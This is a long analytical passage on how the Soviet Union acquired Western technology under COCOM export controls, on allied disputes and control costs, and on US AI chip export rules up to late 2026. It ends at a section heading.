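The Soviet Union acquired much of its Western technology legally. Soviet engineers read published research, and Soviet trade officials openly bought machines that COCOM did not control or had agreed to release. When these methods failed, Soviet agencies turned to smugglers, spies and Western firms willing to lie to their own governments. American officials tended to treat legal and illegal acquisition as one problem, although stricter export controls could have stopped only part of it.

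### Reading, visiting and buying

Published documents were the cheapest source of technology. The U.S. Department of Defense estimated in 1985 that the Soviet Union collected roughly 100,000 technical documents a year and that about 90 per cent of them were unclassified. The department's best example was the space shuttle. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, the most important unclassified material on aerospace came from NASA, the American space agency, and studies it had funded. These papers covered the shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and engines. The department thought they had saved Soviet engineers years of work on their own very similar shuttle.

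Scientific exchanges let Soviet specialists see things that nobody had published. Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, recalls several such visits from the détente years, when he worked on technology policy in Washington. About a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry once got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they made a legal request to add nearly every American computer and chip firm to the tour, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

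Such visits probably contributed less than the stories suggest. Admiral B.R. Inman, then deputy director of central intelligence, told a Senate subcommittee that direct exchanges between scientists and students accounted for only a small percentage of the militarily useful technology the Soviet Union had acquired (Inman 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*).

The Soviet Union could also buy equipment openly and then give it to the armed forces. An April 1982 CIA report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes two huge floating drydocks that Western builders sold for civilian use. The Soviet navy sent one to its Pacific Fleet in 1978 and the other to its Northern Fleet in 1981. They were the only docks in either area that could service its new aircraft carriers, and no Soviet shipyard could have built the docks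 without major alterations.

The Soviet Union also legally bought the Bryant grinders, which made precision ball bearings of the kind used in missile guidance. The US government licensed the sale in 1972, and the Soviet Union eventually imported 164 machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats the sale as a COCOM exception.

The sale became a standard example of the folly of détente, but the CIA's account is more cautious. Several other countries made similar, though slower, grinders, and a few machines of either kind would have met all the needs of Soviet missile designers. The CIA thought even Soviet grinders could probably have produced good enough bearings over a long period, if the factory had thrown away an abnormally large share of its output. On this account, the American machines gave the Soviet Union good bearings in large numbers sooner than it could have made them itself, but probably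 did not give it a capability it could never have had otherwise.

### Smugglers and spies

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a forbidden user through false papers, front companies or third countries. It suited the Soviet Union because a Western trader took most of the risk, and police who caught the trader were unlikely to catch a Soviet official too. The Defense Department describes traders who worked for a fee or commission, set up front companies, and arranged purchase, storage and shipping. They often agreed on the deal in Moscow, and their Soviet customers usually paid by letter of credit.

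Richard Mueller, a West German, was the best known of these traders. He met his Soviet customers in Moscow and at one time had more than 75 firms in six Western countries. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, powerful minicomputers made by the American firm DEC. Soviet engineers wanted them for designing chips. Mueller's front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the computers in the United States, so the customer appeared acceptable to the seller. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way east. Smugglers could route goods through a neutral country such as Sweden, but its authorities could also stop them.

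Spies mostly went after information. William Bell, a radar engineer at the American company Hughes Aircraft, became friends with a neighbour. The neighbour was a Polish intelligence officer and vice-president of Polamco, a machinery importer owned by the Polish government. Bell was short of money, and over three years he accepted $110,000 for microfilm of more than 20 highly classified reports, including ones on the F-15 fighter's radar and the Patriot anti-aircraft missile.

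In its 1982 report, the CIA predicted that these papers would save Poland and the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars. Three years later the Defense Department put the Soviet saving at several tens of millions of roubles, probably a smaller sum, but added that the papers had advanced Soviet technology by about five years. Export controls could have done little to stop Bell, because he was already risking prison under the espionage laws.

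### The shopping list in Moscow

The Soviet Union coordinated much of this collecting through its Military-Industrial Commission (usually called the VPK, its Russian initials), which oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. A weapons designer who wanted a Western product sent a request through his ministry. If the commission approved the request, it assigned a priority, set aside money and chose which agencies should look for the item.

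In the early 1980s, for example, the electronics ministry requested an American machine, made by Fairchild, for testing memory chips. The commission gave the job to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. They obtained a tester, and Soviet engineers copied the design. The U.S. Department of Defense thought this saved them several hundred man-years of development. The original tester could also help them copy Western chips.

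Directorate T, the KGB's branch for scientific and technical intelligence, had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in a network called Line X, usually posing as science attachés or trade officials. Military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom were expected to collect technical information. The GRU probably filled more requests than the KGB for several weapons industries, including ten times as many for military communications. East European intelligence services, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and other civilian bodies also took part in the collection.

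Each year the ministries reported how they had used what they received, and the commission sent the totals to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, or about 2.5 billion over five years. It can't have spent all of this, since it met only about a third of requests each year, so we can't tell from these figures whether the programme saved more than it spent. The claimed savings also exclude the value of getting a weapon earlier. The Defense Department noted that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but it thought these estimates were, if anything, too low.

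The commission mostly wanted single items to study or copy. The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran a second programme with the intelligence services to buy factory equipment in bulk. Its purchases included crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for chips, and diffusion furnaces, which help to form circuits in it. Mueller's business was mainly with this programme.

Western governments learned much of this from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected. According to Oleson (2024), he already knew a man connected with France's counter-espionage service, who had once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. In 1981 Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell, began passing them KGB documents, about 4,000 in all. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer.

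The Farewell documents named more than 200 Line X officers, and Weiss says Western governments expelled or otherwise neutralised about that many officers and sources. In 1983 alone, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet officials. Weiss believes the core of Soviet technology collection collapsed and never recovered. That seems too strong, because traders like Mueller were not KGB officers and the east European services kept working. The East German Stasi was still obtaining Western chip technology in 1988.

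Weiss also says the CIA used Vetrov's lists to plant faulty chips and misleading designs on Soviet collectors. If so, some items the ministries counted as gains may have harmed them. But Weiss had proposed the operation himself, and since he says the Soviets never detected it, its success is hard to check from the Soviet side.

Weiss also reports a higher success rate than the Defense Department does. He says that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, whereas the department says that all the agencies together met about a third of the commission's requests each year. Both figures could be right, because Line X was only one of the collectors and a request that failed one year might succeed the next.

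### What "75 percent" counted

In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that the Soviet intelligence services had obtained "some 75 percent" of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The figure is a share of the technology that came from the West, not of all the technology the Soviet armed forces used.

He also included what the intelligence services collected openly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes him as saying they worked "either overtly or through typical James Bond operations". Inman had given a figure of about 70 per cent that May, which also included open collection. Both men were counting items by who had collected them. The Soviet Union considered an international radar conference its most valuable conference for military research, and any papers a GRU officer brought back from it presumably counted towards the total in the same way as Bell's microfilm.

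A similar figure comes closer to measuring what got past Western controls. The U.S. Department of Defense reported that about 76 per cent of the documents and equipment the Soviets judged most significant were probably classified, embargoed or under some other government control. Even this figure doesn't separate export controls from secrecy laws. It covers only a small, especially valuable part of what the Soviets acquired, and it doesn't measure how much they wanted and failed to get.

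### Eight machines for a Leningrad shipyard

The most damaging known violation by firms in COCOM countries involved milling machines for ship propellers. A propeller blade has a complicated curved surface, and small errors in its shape can make it noisier in the water. To cut it accurately, a machine must coordinate several movements of the cutting tool and the metal at once. Each controlled movement is called an axis, and machines that can coordinate more axes can cut more complicated shapes.

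Toshiba Machine was a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by the electronics company Toshiba. It had turned down Soviet requests for controlled machine tools, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the French government later excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" COCOM's limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that COCOM "did not work very well".

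Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine supplied eight machines to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. Four could coordinate nine axes and the other four could coordinate five. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, made the computerised controllers that guided them. The sale went through two Japanese trading companies, Itochu and the much smaller Wako. To get an export licence, Wako described the machines as a simpler type of lathe, and the Japanese trade ministry did not notice. Employees of all three Japanese companies knew the sale was illegal.

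A Wako employee, Hitori Kumagai, revealed the scheme, and by the end of 1986 the US government knew about it. The Pentagon investigated and told the Japanese government in March 1987 that the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine's offices on 30 April and arrested two of its executives four weeks later. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen and gave the executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year.

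The political punishment was much heavier than the legal one. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba electronics with hammers for the cameras, and many wanted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Prime Minister Nakasone sent Trade Minister Hajime Tamura to Washington to apologise to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. Japan also raised its penalties for illegal exports.

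Toshiba also mounted one of the largest lobbying campaigns Washington had seen, arguing that the parent company should not be punished for what its subsidiary had done. This partly worked. The 1988 trade act banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, but it barred the parent company only from US government contracts for the same period. Congress imposed similar penalties on Kongsberg and its trading subsidiary.

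Japan and Norway took most of the blame in the scandal, but companies in other countries had also supplied the Soviet Union. Norwegian police traced more than a hundred machine tools with Kongsberg controllers that had gone there since the mid-1970s. Most came from French, West German and Italian manufacturers. Many of them were simpler than the Toshiba machines, so some of the sales may have been legal.

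### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

American critics made very large claims about the damage. Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman, said that the machines had halved the distance at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones. He thought the United States would need 30 new submarines, costing $30 billion, to compensate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also accepts a direct link and describes the submarines with the new propellers as "untrackable" by NATO's sensors.

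The Soviet navy had been working to make its submarines quieter before the machines arrived. The U.S. Department of Defense says the embargoed equipment that the Soviet Union acquired in the late 1970s included narrow-band analysers for this purpose. These instruments separate a sound into its frequencies, so an engineer can identify which pump or gear is making the noise. The Victor III attack submarines, which entered service in the late 1970s, were already quieter than earlier Soviet types.

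The Baltic Shipyard seems to have had other machines that could cut propellers. The Norwegian list includes three French machines with Kongsberg controllers that went there in 1975 or 1976, each able to coordinate four or five axes. If the list is right, the Toshiba machines improved a workshop that already had modern propeller tools. Better propellers also would not have reduced the noise from a submarine's engines and pumps.

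The Pentagon's claim could still be partly true. A navy can fit new propellers to submarines already in service, so the machines might have made a difference by 1987, within a few years of delivery. Nine-axis machines may also have let the shipyard make accurate propellers faster and in larger numbers. The timing is consistent with the machines contributing to the improvement, but it does not show how much they contributed. The Pentagon was pressing its allies for tighter controls at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasise the damage. The machines probably helped with a programme that the Soviet navy had started years earlier.

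### What got through

Leakage worked best as a source of samples. Between 1976 and 1980, the Military-Industrial Commission's collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and over 400,000 documents. Soviet engineers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve weapons and other military equipment. A single circuit or missile part could be enough for a design bureau whose engineers could work out how to copy it.

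The Defense Department said that by the early 1980s Western technology was helping some 5,000 Soviet military projects a year. But the help was often fairly modest. According to the Los Angeles Times, it raised the "technical levels" of 66 per cent of the projects, which could mean almost anything from a better component to a better weapon. It shortened or removed stages of research in another 27 per cent. Only about 7 per cent were started or redirected because of what Soviet collectors had found.

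The Soviet Union also obtained production tools, which could do more lasting damage than finished products because a single grinder can make bearings for years. Smugglers brought in considerable quantities of chip-making equipment. In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, 99 diffusion furnaces, ten machines for lining up circuit patterns and three chip testers. The next year's acquisitions included 24 pullers and 64 furnaces but only one tester. These examples are not a complete account, but they suggest that the supply was uneven.

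Ordinary chips may have been easier to get regularly. The U.S. Department of Defense thought trading companies might be shipping as many as 100 million American and Japanese chips a year to the Soviet bloc, but it did not say what kinds they were or how it had reached that number. Chips are small and easy to hide among other goods, so smugglers could plausibly have moved them in bulk.

Large machines were harder to hide, and a single seizure could stop an entire order. After the 1983 seizure of Mueller's VAX computers, the Soviet engineers waiting for them could not order seven replacements from DEC.

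## Why did COCOM's members quarrel, and what did the controls cost them?

COCOM's members agreed on who the enemy was, but some stood to lose more trade than others by restricting exports to it. Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* reports that the other members exported about $16 billion of manufactured goods to the Soviet bloc in 1985, while the United States exported well under $1 billion. A West German machine builder might therefore lose a regular customer because of a new restriction, while an American rival had no sales to that customer in the first place.

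COCOM's members also disagreed about whether trade with the East was bad. West European governments thought it normal and even desirable, and expected it to make relations with the East more peaceful (Labbé and van Ham, in *West European Approach Towards COCOM*). Their countries would have been the battlefield in a war, so they had good reason both to fear the Soviet army and to stay on tolerable terms with Moscow.

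COCOM approval had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's sale. But each government enforced the rules itself, and one that expected an objection could decide that its firm's product fell below COCOM's limits and never submit the case. In 1988 the British engineering firm Simon-Carves contracted to build a $450 million factory-automation plant in the Soviet Union. Washington complained that Britain should have taken the deal to COCOM, but the British government read the rules differently. A year later France's Alcatel agreed to sell the Soviets telephone switching technology over American objections. Kuttner's *Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues that this was a vicious circle, in which American officials expected their allies to be lax and so ran a stricter system of their own, and the allies came to see the controls as an American project in which they had little stake.

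### Britain and the China embargo

COCOM's members first split openly over China. In 1952 they set up ChinCom, which banned the sale to China of about 200 kinds of goods that members could still sell to the Soviet Union. Officials called these extra restrictions the "China differential". The restrictions cost American exporters nothing, because the United States had already banned all its own exports to China. But Britain governed Hong Kong, which depended on trade with the mainland, and British firms had done business in China for generations. Japan had lost one of its main pre-war markets.

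The differential, the extra controls on exports to China, became harder to defend after the Korean armistice of July 1953. The Trans-Siberian Railway had worried the CIA's director in 1954, and the British later cited it as a reason to loosen the controls. They argued that if China could get the goods through Moscow anyway, the extra ban only added the cost of freight. Dulles, the American secretary of state, replied that easing the embargo would reward a hostile government and alarm America's friends in Asia, although Eisenhower had doubts about the policy.

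In the spring of 1957 the United States offered to release some of the goods that were controlled for China but not for the Soviet bloc. Britain wanted to abolish this differential entirely, and talks in Paris failed to produce a compromise. On 30 May Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain would apply the same restrictions to China as to the Soviet bloc. The State Department said it was disappointed, but the United States did not punish Britain. Most of the other members soon followed Britain, including Japan in July. The United States kept its own embargo on China for more than a decade.

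Britain stayed in COCOM and kept observing the Soviet list. But other governments had little reason to hold back their own firms while British firms took the orders, so one large member could end the differential for everyone.

### Two computers for Soviet physicists

The unanimity rule worked better for Washington when an ally wanted permission for a single sale. In the late 1960s International Computers Limited (ICL), Britain's main computer manufacturer, wanted to sell two of its large 1906A machines to a Soviet high-energy physics institute near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The institute had what was then the world's most powerful particle accelerator, and western European physicists worked there.

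Britain presented the sale as support for open, civilian science. American officials objected that a computer able to analyse particle collisions could also do calculations for nuclear weapons. Both were right, which was the usual difficulty with general-purpose computers. British ministers took the case up with the Nixon administration, which dropped its objection in 1971 in return for safeguards, including access for Western staff to check how the institute was using the computers.

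The sale went through after a long delay, on conditions that Washington had largely set. The delay looked suspicious in London because ICL competed with IBM and other American firms. American policy had relaxed by the time the Ford administration approved Control Data's Cyber sales, but a British manufacturer could understandably have thought that Washington held British firms to stricter rules than American ones.

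### The Siberian pipeline

The worst quarrel concerned goods that COCOM did not control. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a gas pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres from Siberia to its western border. European banks would lend the money, European firms would supply much of the equipment, and the Soviet Union would pay them back by selling gas. European governments wanted the jobs and an alternative to Middle Eastern oil. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and give it a hold over Europe's energy supply.

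Poland declared martial law on 13 December 1981. On 29 December Reagan stopped American firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This prevented General Electric from supplying rotors for the turbines that would drive the pipeline's compressors. But European firms held the turbine contracts, using General Electric's designs, and the French company Alsthom had a licence to make the rotors itself. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, including for contracts they had already signed.

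John Brown, a British engineering company, had an order for 21 of these turbines. The new rule let officials in Washington forbid the company to ship them from its works in Scotland. Even Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend". *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the French foreign minister called the policy economic warfare against America's own allies.

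The European Community protested on 12 August that the sanctions broke international law. Thatcher's government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to order British firms to carry out their contracts. France gave a similar order to Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, so the subsidiary had to break either French or American law. It shipped its compressors at the end of August, and the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. The department then penalised other European firms that had delivered equipment, including John Brown.

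Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He announced that the allies had agreed to work out a common policy on trade with the East, including stronger controls on strategic goods. The French government promptly denied that it had joined any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and western Europe began to receive the gas in 1984.

The sanctions did more lasting harm to American suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that four years later, European companies were still telling visitors from the National Academies that they were switching to non-American sources, partly because the episode had convinced them that the United States was unreliable. *Business Costs and Business Policy for Export Controls* (1987), based on interviews with business people and officials on both sides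 of the Atlantic, found that the measurable costs to American companies were far higher than the government's estimates.

### American law on foreign soil

The pipeline sanctions were an extreme use of the principle behind American re-export licences, that US export law still applied to American goods after they left the country. For example, a Belgian firm that built a measuring instrument around an American microprocessor and wanted to sell it to Brazil might need Washington's permission to re-export the chip, as well as any Belgian licence. The rule could also cover foreign products made with American technology, even if they contained no American parts. No other COCOM member had re-export controls.

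The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) found American re-export controls largely redundant for sales from COCOM countries to the Soviet bloc, because the selling country's government had to license them anyway. Most members refused to help enforce the American rules, which they considered an intrusion on their sovereignty. Many foreign firms evidently ignored the rules, since independent foreign companies accounted for only about 10 per cent of re-export applications by value. American firms and their affiliates submitted the rest, so rules meant to control foreigners fell mostly on American multinationals.

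Supporters of re-export controls argued that the allies enforced their own rules badly. Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that an American product did the same damage in Soviet hands whether it came directly from the United States or through an ally. He was writing soon after the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, when this was hard to dispute. But re-export licences could do little about this problem, because most independent foreign firms never applied for them.

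The controls made some buyers avoid American products. Kuttner reports that many west European businesses tried to "de-Americanize" goods that had once contained American components. In May 1985 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on distribution licences, which let a firm ship repeatedly to approved foreign dealers. The National Academies found that the licence holders they surveyed lost or removed 1,175 of these dealers, or 32 per cent, over the next year, although unrelated causes explained about half of the reduction.

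Denying technology to an ally could also create a competitor. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let France buy its most powerful computers for the French nuclear weapons programme. In 1966 the French government sponsored a new firm, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique, partly because of this refusal and partly because General Electric had recently taken over Machines Bull. Kuttner writes that France established Machines Bull in response to the refusal, but that company dated from the 1930s.

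### Was security an excuse?

By the 1980s the allies increasingly suspected that Washington was defining items on COCOM's list in ways that would stop European and Japanese sales but spare American firms (Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*). COCOM's procedure gave them grounds for worry, because the American government learned from requests for exceptions what European companies planned to sell and to whom, often months before the companies could deliver.

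American policy on China made the suspicion worse. After years of urging its allies to restrict sales to China, the United States sent COCOM large numbers of its own requests to sell advanced technology there, peaking at 3,800 in 1985. According to Kuttner, European and Japanese officials suspected that the Americans wanted an economic sphere of influence as well as a counterweight to Moscow.

American grain sales to the Soviet Union also caused resentment. Reagan had lifted Carter's grain embargo in 1981, so American farmers were still selling to the Soviets while he tried to stop Britain from selling them turbines. His officials answered that buying grain used up Soviet hard currency, whereas the pipeline would earn it. That difference was real, but the policy also benefited American farmers.

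The controls put American firms at a disadvantage, though, even if Washington meant them to win business. The United States controlled 27 categories of dual-use goods that COCOM did not. By Kuttner's account, an American firm waited an average of 54 days for an individual licence, while a Japanese firm waited two or three. In 1989 the West German company Siemens concluded a billion-dollar deal to sell personal computers to the Soviet Union, while the Commerce Department discouraged the American firm Atari from applying for a licence for a similar sale. Caterpillar had also lost an order for pipe-laying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu because of the pipeline sanctions.

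The suspicion therefore does not convincingly explain American policy as a whole. It may still have been right about particular cases, because officials who sincerely wanted strict controls could also listen to a company that hoped to keep a rival out. COCOM's secrecy made this hard to prove or disprove. American officials, in turn, suspected their allies of enforcing the rules loosely to help their own exporters, and the evidence for that was rather better.

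### The $9.3 billion estimate

American companies had long complained about lost sales, but nobody had a credible figure for the total. The National Academies commissioned an estimate from the economic consultant William Finan, who calculated that the controls directly cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

Finan compared the existing system with one in which every COCOM country applied the same controls in the same way. His figure therefore estimates what it cost the United States to be stricter than its partners. It does not measure the cost of COCOM itself or the cost to the other members.

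He began with scientific instruments, because a policy change had created something like an experiment. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring individual licences for about half the categories of analytic instruments, then restored the requirement for many of them eight months later. After allowing for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production, the analysis found that exports rose about 7 per cent above the level otherwise expected, then fell 12 per cent below it after the controls returned.

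Finan chose 10 per cent from this range as the share of sales lost, and applied it to all individually licensed American exports to COCOM countries except Canada. He used a rate about a quarter higher for other Western countries. He assumed half the rate for goods under bulk licences, which cover many shipments, and a tenth of the rate for related goods that needed no individual approval. These assumptions gave an estimate of $5.9 billion in lost sales to Western countries.

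For the Soviet bloc he started with the $14.4 billion of manufactured goods that he thought western Europe and Japan had sold there without needing special licences. American firms had about 20 per cent of world trade in manufactures. He assumed that under equal rules they could have won half that share of the bloc's imports:

$14.4 billion × 0.10 ≈ $1.4 billion.

The remaining $2 billion consisted of paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lost profits, at $0.5 billion each. Finan also multiplied the $7.3 billion in lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars, which gave a loss of about 188,000 jobs. After adding the effects of lower spending elsewhere in the economy, he estimated that national output fell by $17.1 billion.

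Most of the estimate depends on what happened to one kind of laboratory equipment over about 18 months. Finan saw no reason to think this equipment was unusual, but he called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate. He believed it was too low because it omitted, for example, small firms that the rules had discouraged from exporting at all. But his total counts some money twice, since firms would have paid for much of the lost research out of the lost sales.

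A more basic objection is that the economy loses less than the full value of the lost sales. *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (Elwell 2000), a Congressional Research Service paper, explains that the workers and factories that would have made the missing exports can usually make something else, though less profitably. From studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell guessed that the economy loses between 5 and 35 per cent of the value of the lost exports. Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion, this gives roughly $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion, plus the cost of paperwork. That range leaves out any long-term damage to innovation, which Elwell considered possible but much less certain. The same objection applies to the 188,000 jobs, since many of those workers would have found other employment.

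The estimate's critics in Washington mostly attacked its sponsors. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, dismissed the National Academies' report as the work of "largely interested parties" because the panel included executives from companies such as Hewlett-Packard. But the panel's chairman was a former Air Force chief of staff, and another member was Admiral Inman, who had helped start the campaign for tighter controls in 1982.

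Lichenstein argued that companies were exaggerating their losses, since in 1984 the government had refused licences on national security grounds for only $58.2 million of exports, less than 0.03 per cent of the total. But that figure excludes Finan's main concern, customers who went elsewhere without waiting for a licensing decision. In the panel's survey of 170 companies, 38 per cent had existing customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier to avoid the controls.

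The panel was more cautious about the estimate than many people who later quoted it, publishing it as a guide to the possible scale of the costs but saying that its findings were not based on it. The Defense Department's estimate of the benefits was no firmer. Experts working for the department studied 79 refused sales and calculated that approving them would have forced the West to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence over 13 years. They did not check whether the Soviet Union could get the same technology elsewhere or make use of it, and the department did not give the panel the underlying data.

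Later research at least supports the view that the lost sales were large. In *Sizing Up US Export Disincentives*, Richardson and Sundaram estimate that American controls deterred $15 billion to $25 billion of high-technology exports in the early 1990s. The panel proposed that Western countries adopt common controls on trade with the East and relax controls on trade among themselves.

### Why the members stayed

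COCOM survived all this for more than four decades, in large part because its members were also military allies. A government that walked out would have been quarrelling with the United States, which protected it from the Soviet army. According to Kuttner, France stopped cooperating with COCOM only briefly when it left NATO's military command in 1966. American aid had helped bring the members in, and by the time it dwindled, they had a working committee and several years of practice in bargaining with one another.

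They also wanted American technology. A country outside the system could expect more trouble buying American computers and components. According to the National Academies, American officials delayed or refused licences to put pressure on non-members during talks about export controls. Neutral Sweden and Austria adopted controls similar to COCOM's without joining. European firms resented American licensing, but most would have objected more to losing their American suppliers.

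COCOM's members gave up little trade. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10 per cent of their total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and COCOM restricted only part of that. Losing a contract could be serious for a toolmaker or a town that depended on it, but no member's economy depended on selling computers to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also could not easily have replaced Western markets for the members' exports, because it was short of hard currency.

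Finally, the members could shorten the list when enough of them had lost patience with it. They had done so in 1954, and Britain's break over China in 1957 removed the restrictions that its partners found hardest to justify, while the rest survived. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, Washington usually accepted a smaller embargo and concentrated on getting the allies to enforce it. It was slower to give way in the 1980s. As late as 1990, China had easier access to Western technology than Poland, Hungary or Czechoslovakia, whose communist governments had fallen the year before. The Europeans protested, and the easier terms of June 1990 gave eastern Europe nearly the same access that China had had for years.

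## Do the AI chip restrictions serve the same purpose as COCOM?

Like COCOM, the first US restrictions on AI chips aimed to hold back an adversary's armed forces. American officials and executives have since defended the restrictions on other grounds, such as keeping a general lead in AI or winning a race to build the most powerful systems. Some opponents of the restrictions think the United States would be safer if it sold China more chips. COCOM is a useful precedent for some of these arguments but almost irrelevant to others.

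### The rules and their stated purposes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. It also cited military-civil fusion, China's policy of getting civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology. A summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), quotes BIS's announcement as referring to "high-end chips used in military applications".

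In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) redrew the limits because Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had developed products that fell just below them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. BIS also extended the restrictions to more countries and to foreign branches of firms based in China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the restrictions' military purpose and added that China hoped AI would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

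The December 2024 rule extended controls to more chip-making equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It relied partly on new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security said these versions were meant to make it harder for certain countries and firms to produce advanced chips.

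In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. It also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced unpublished AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that the aim was to keep the most advanced models from countries of concern while letting approved users elsewhere benefit from AI. Firms had until 15 May to comply, but days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

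Policy on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2023 limits, changed twice in 2025. In April the administration began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia said officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume.

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, although Nvidia has since released better chips. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing them case by case. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

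An exporter may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. The sale must not delay American orders or break the rules on military users, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the purpose as maintaining American "technological superiority" and leadership in AI. The conditions are meant, among other things, to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

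On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access, which means using chips in a data centre elsewhere without taking possession of them. The rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around the existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It also formally ended the diffusion rule. The new rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

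The stated purpose of the chip restrictions has changed. Officials wrote mostly about weapons and surveillance in 2022 and mostly about American leadership in January 2026. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it referred to national security but did not mention China's armed forces.

### How many H200s reached China?

The United States approved far more chips than the Chinese government let in. The US cleared almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

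By early November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200 chips each. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping the chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

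Nobody has published a total, but these reports suggest that tens of thousands of licensed H200s have reached mainland China. Nvidia's accounts fit that estimate. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 120,000 chips, though some may still be in Hong Kong.

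Nvidia's accounts are harder to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded the sales in another period or not yet recorded them, but the 600,000 figure also warrants some caution because it came from two unnamed people.

### Three arguments for restricting chips

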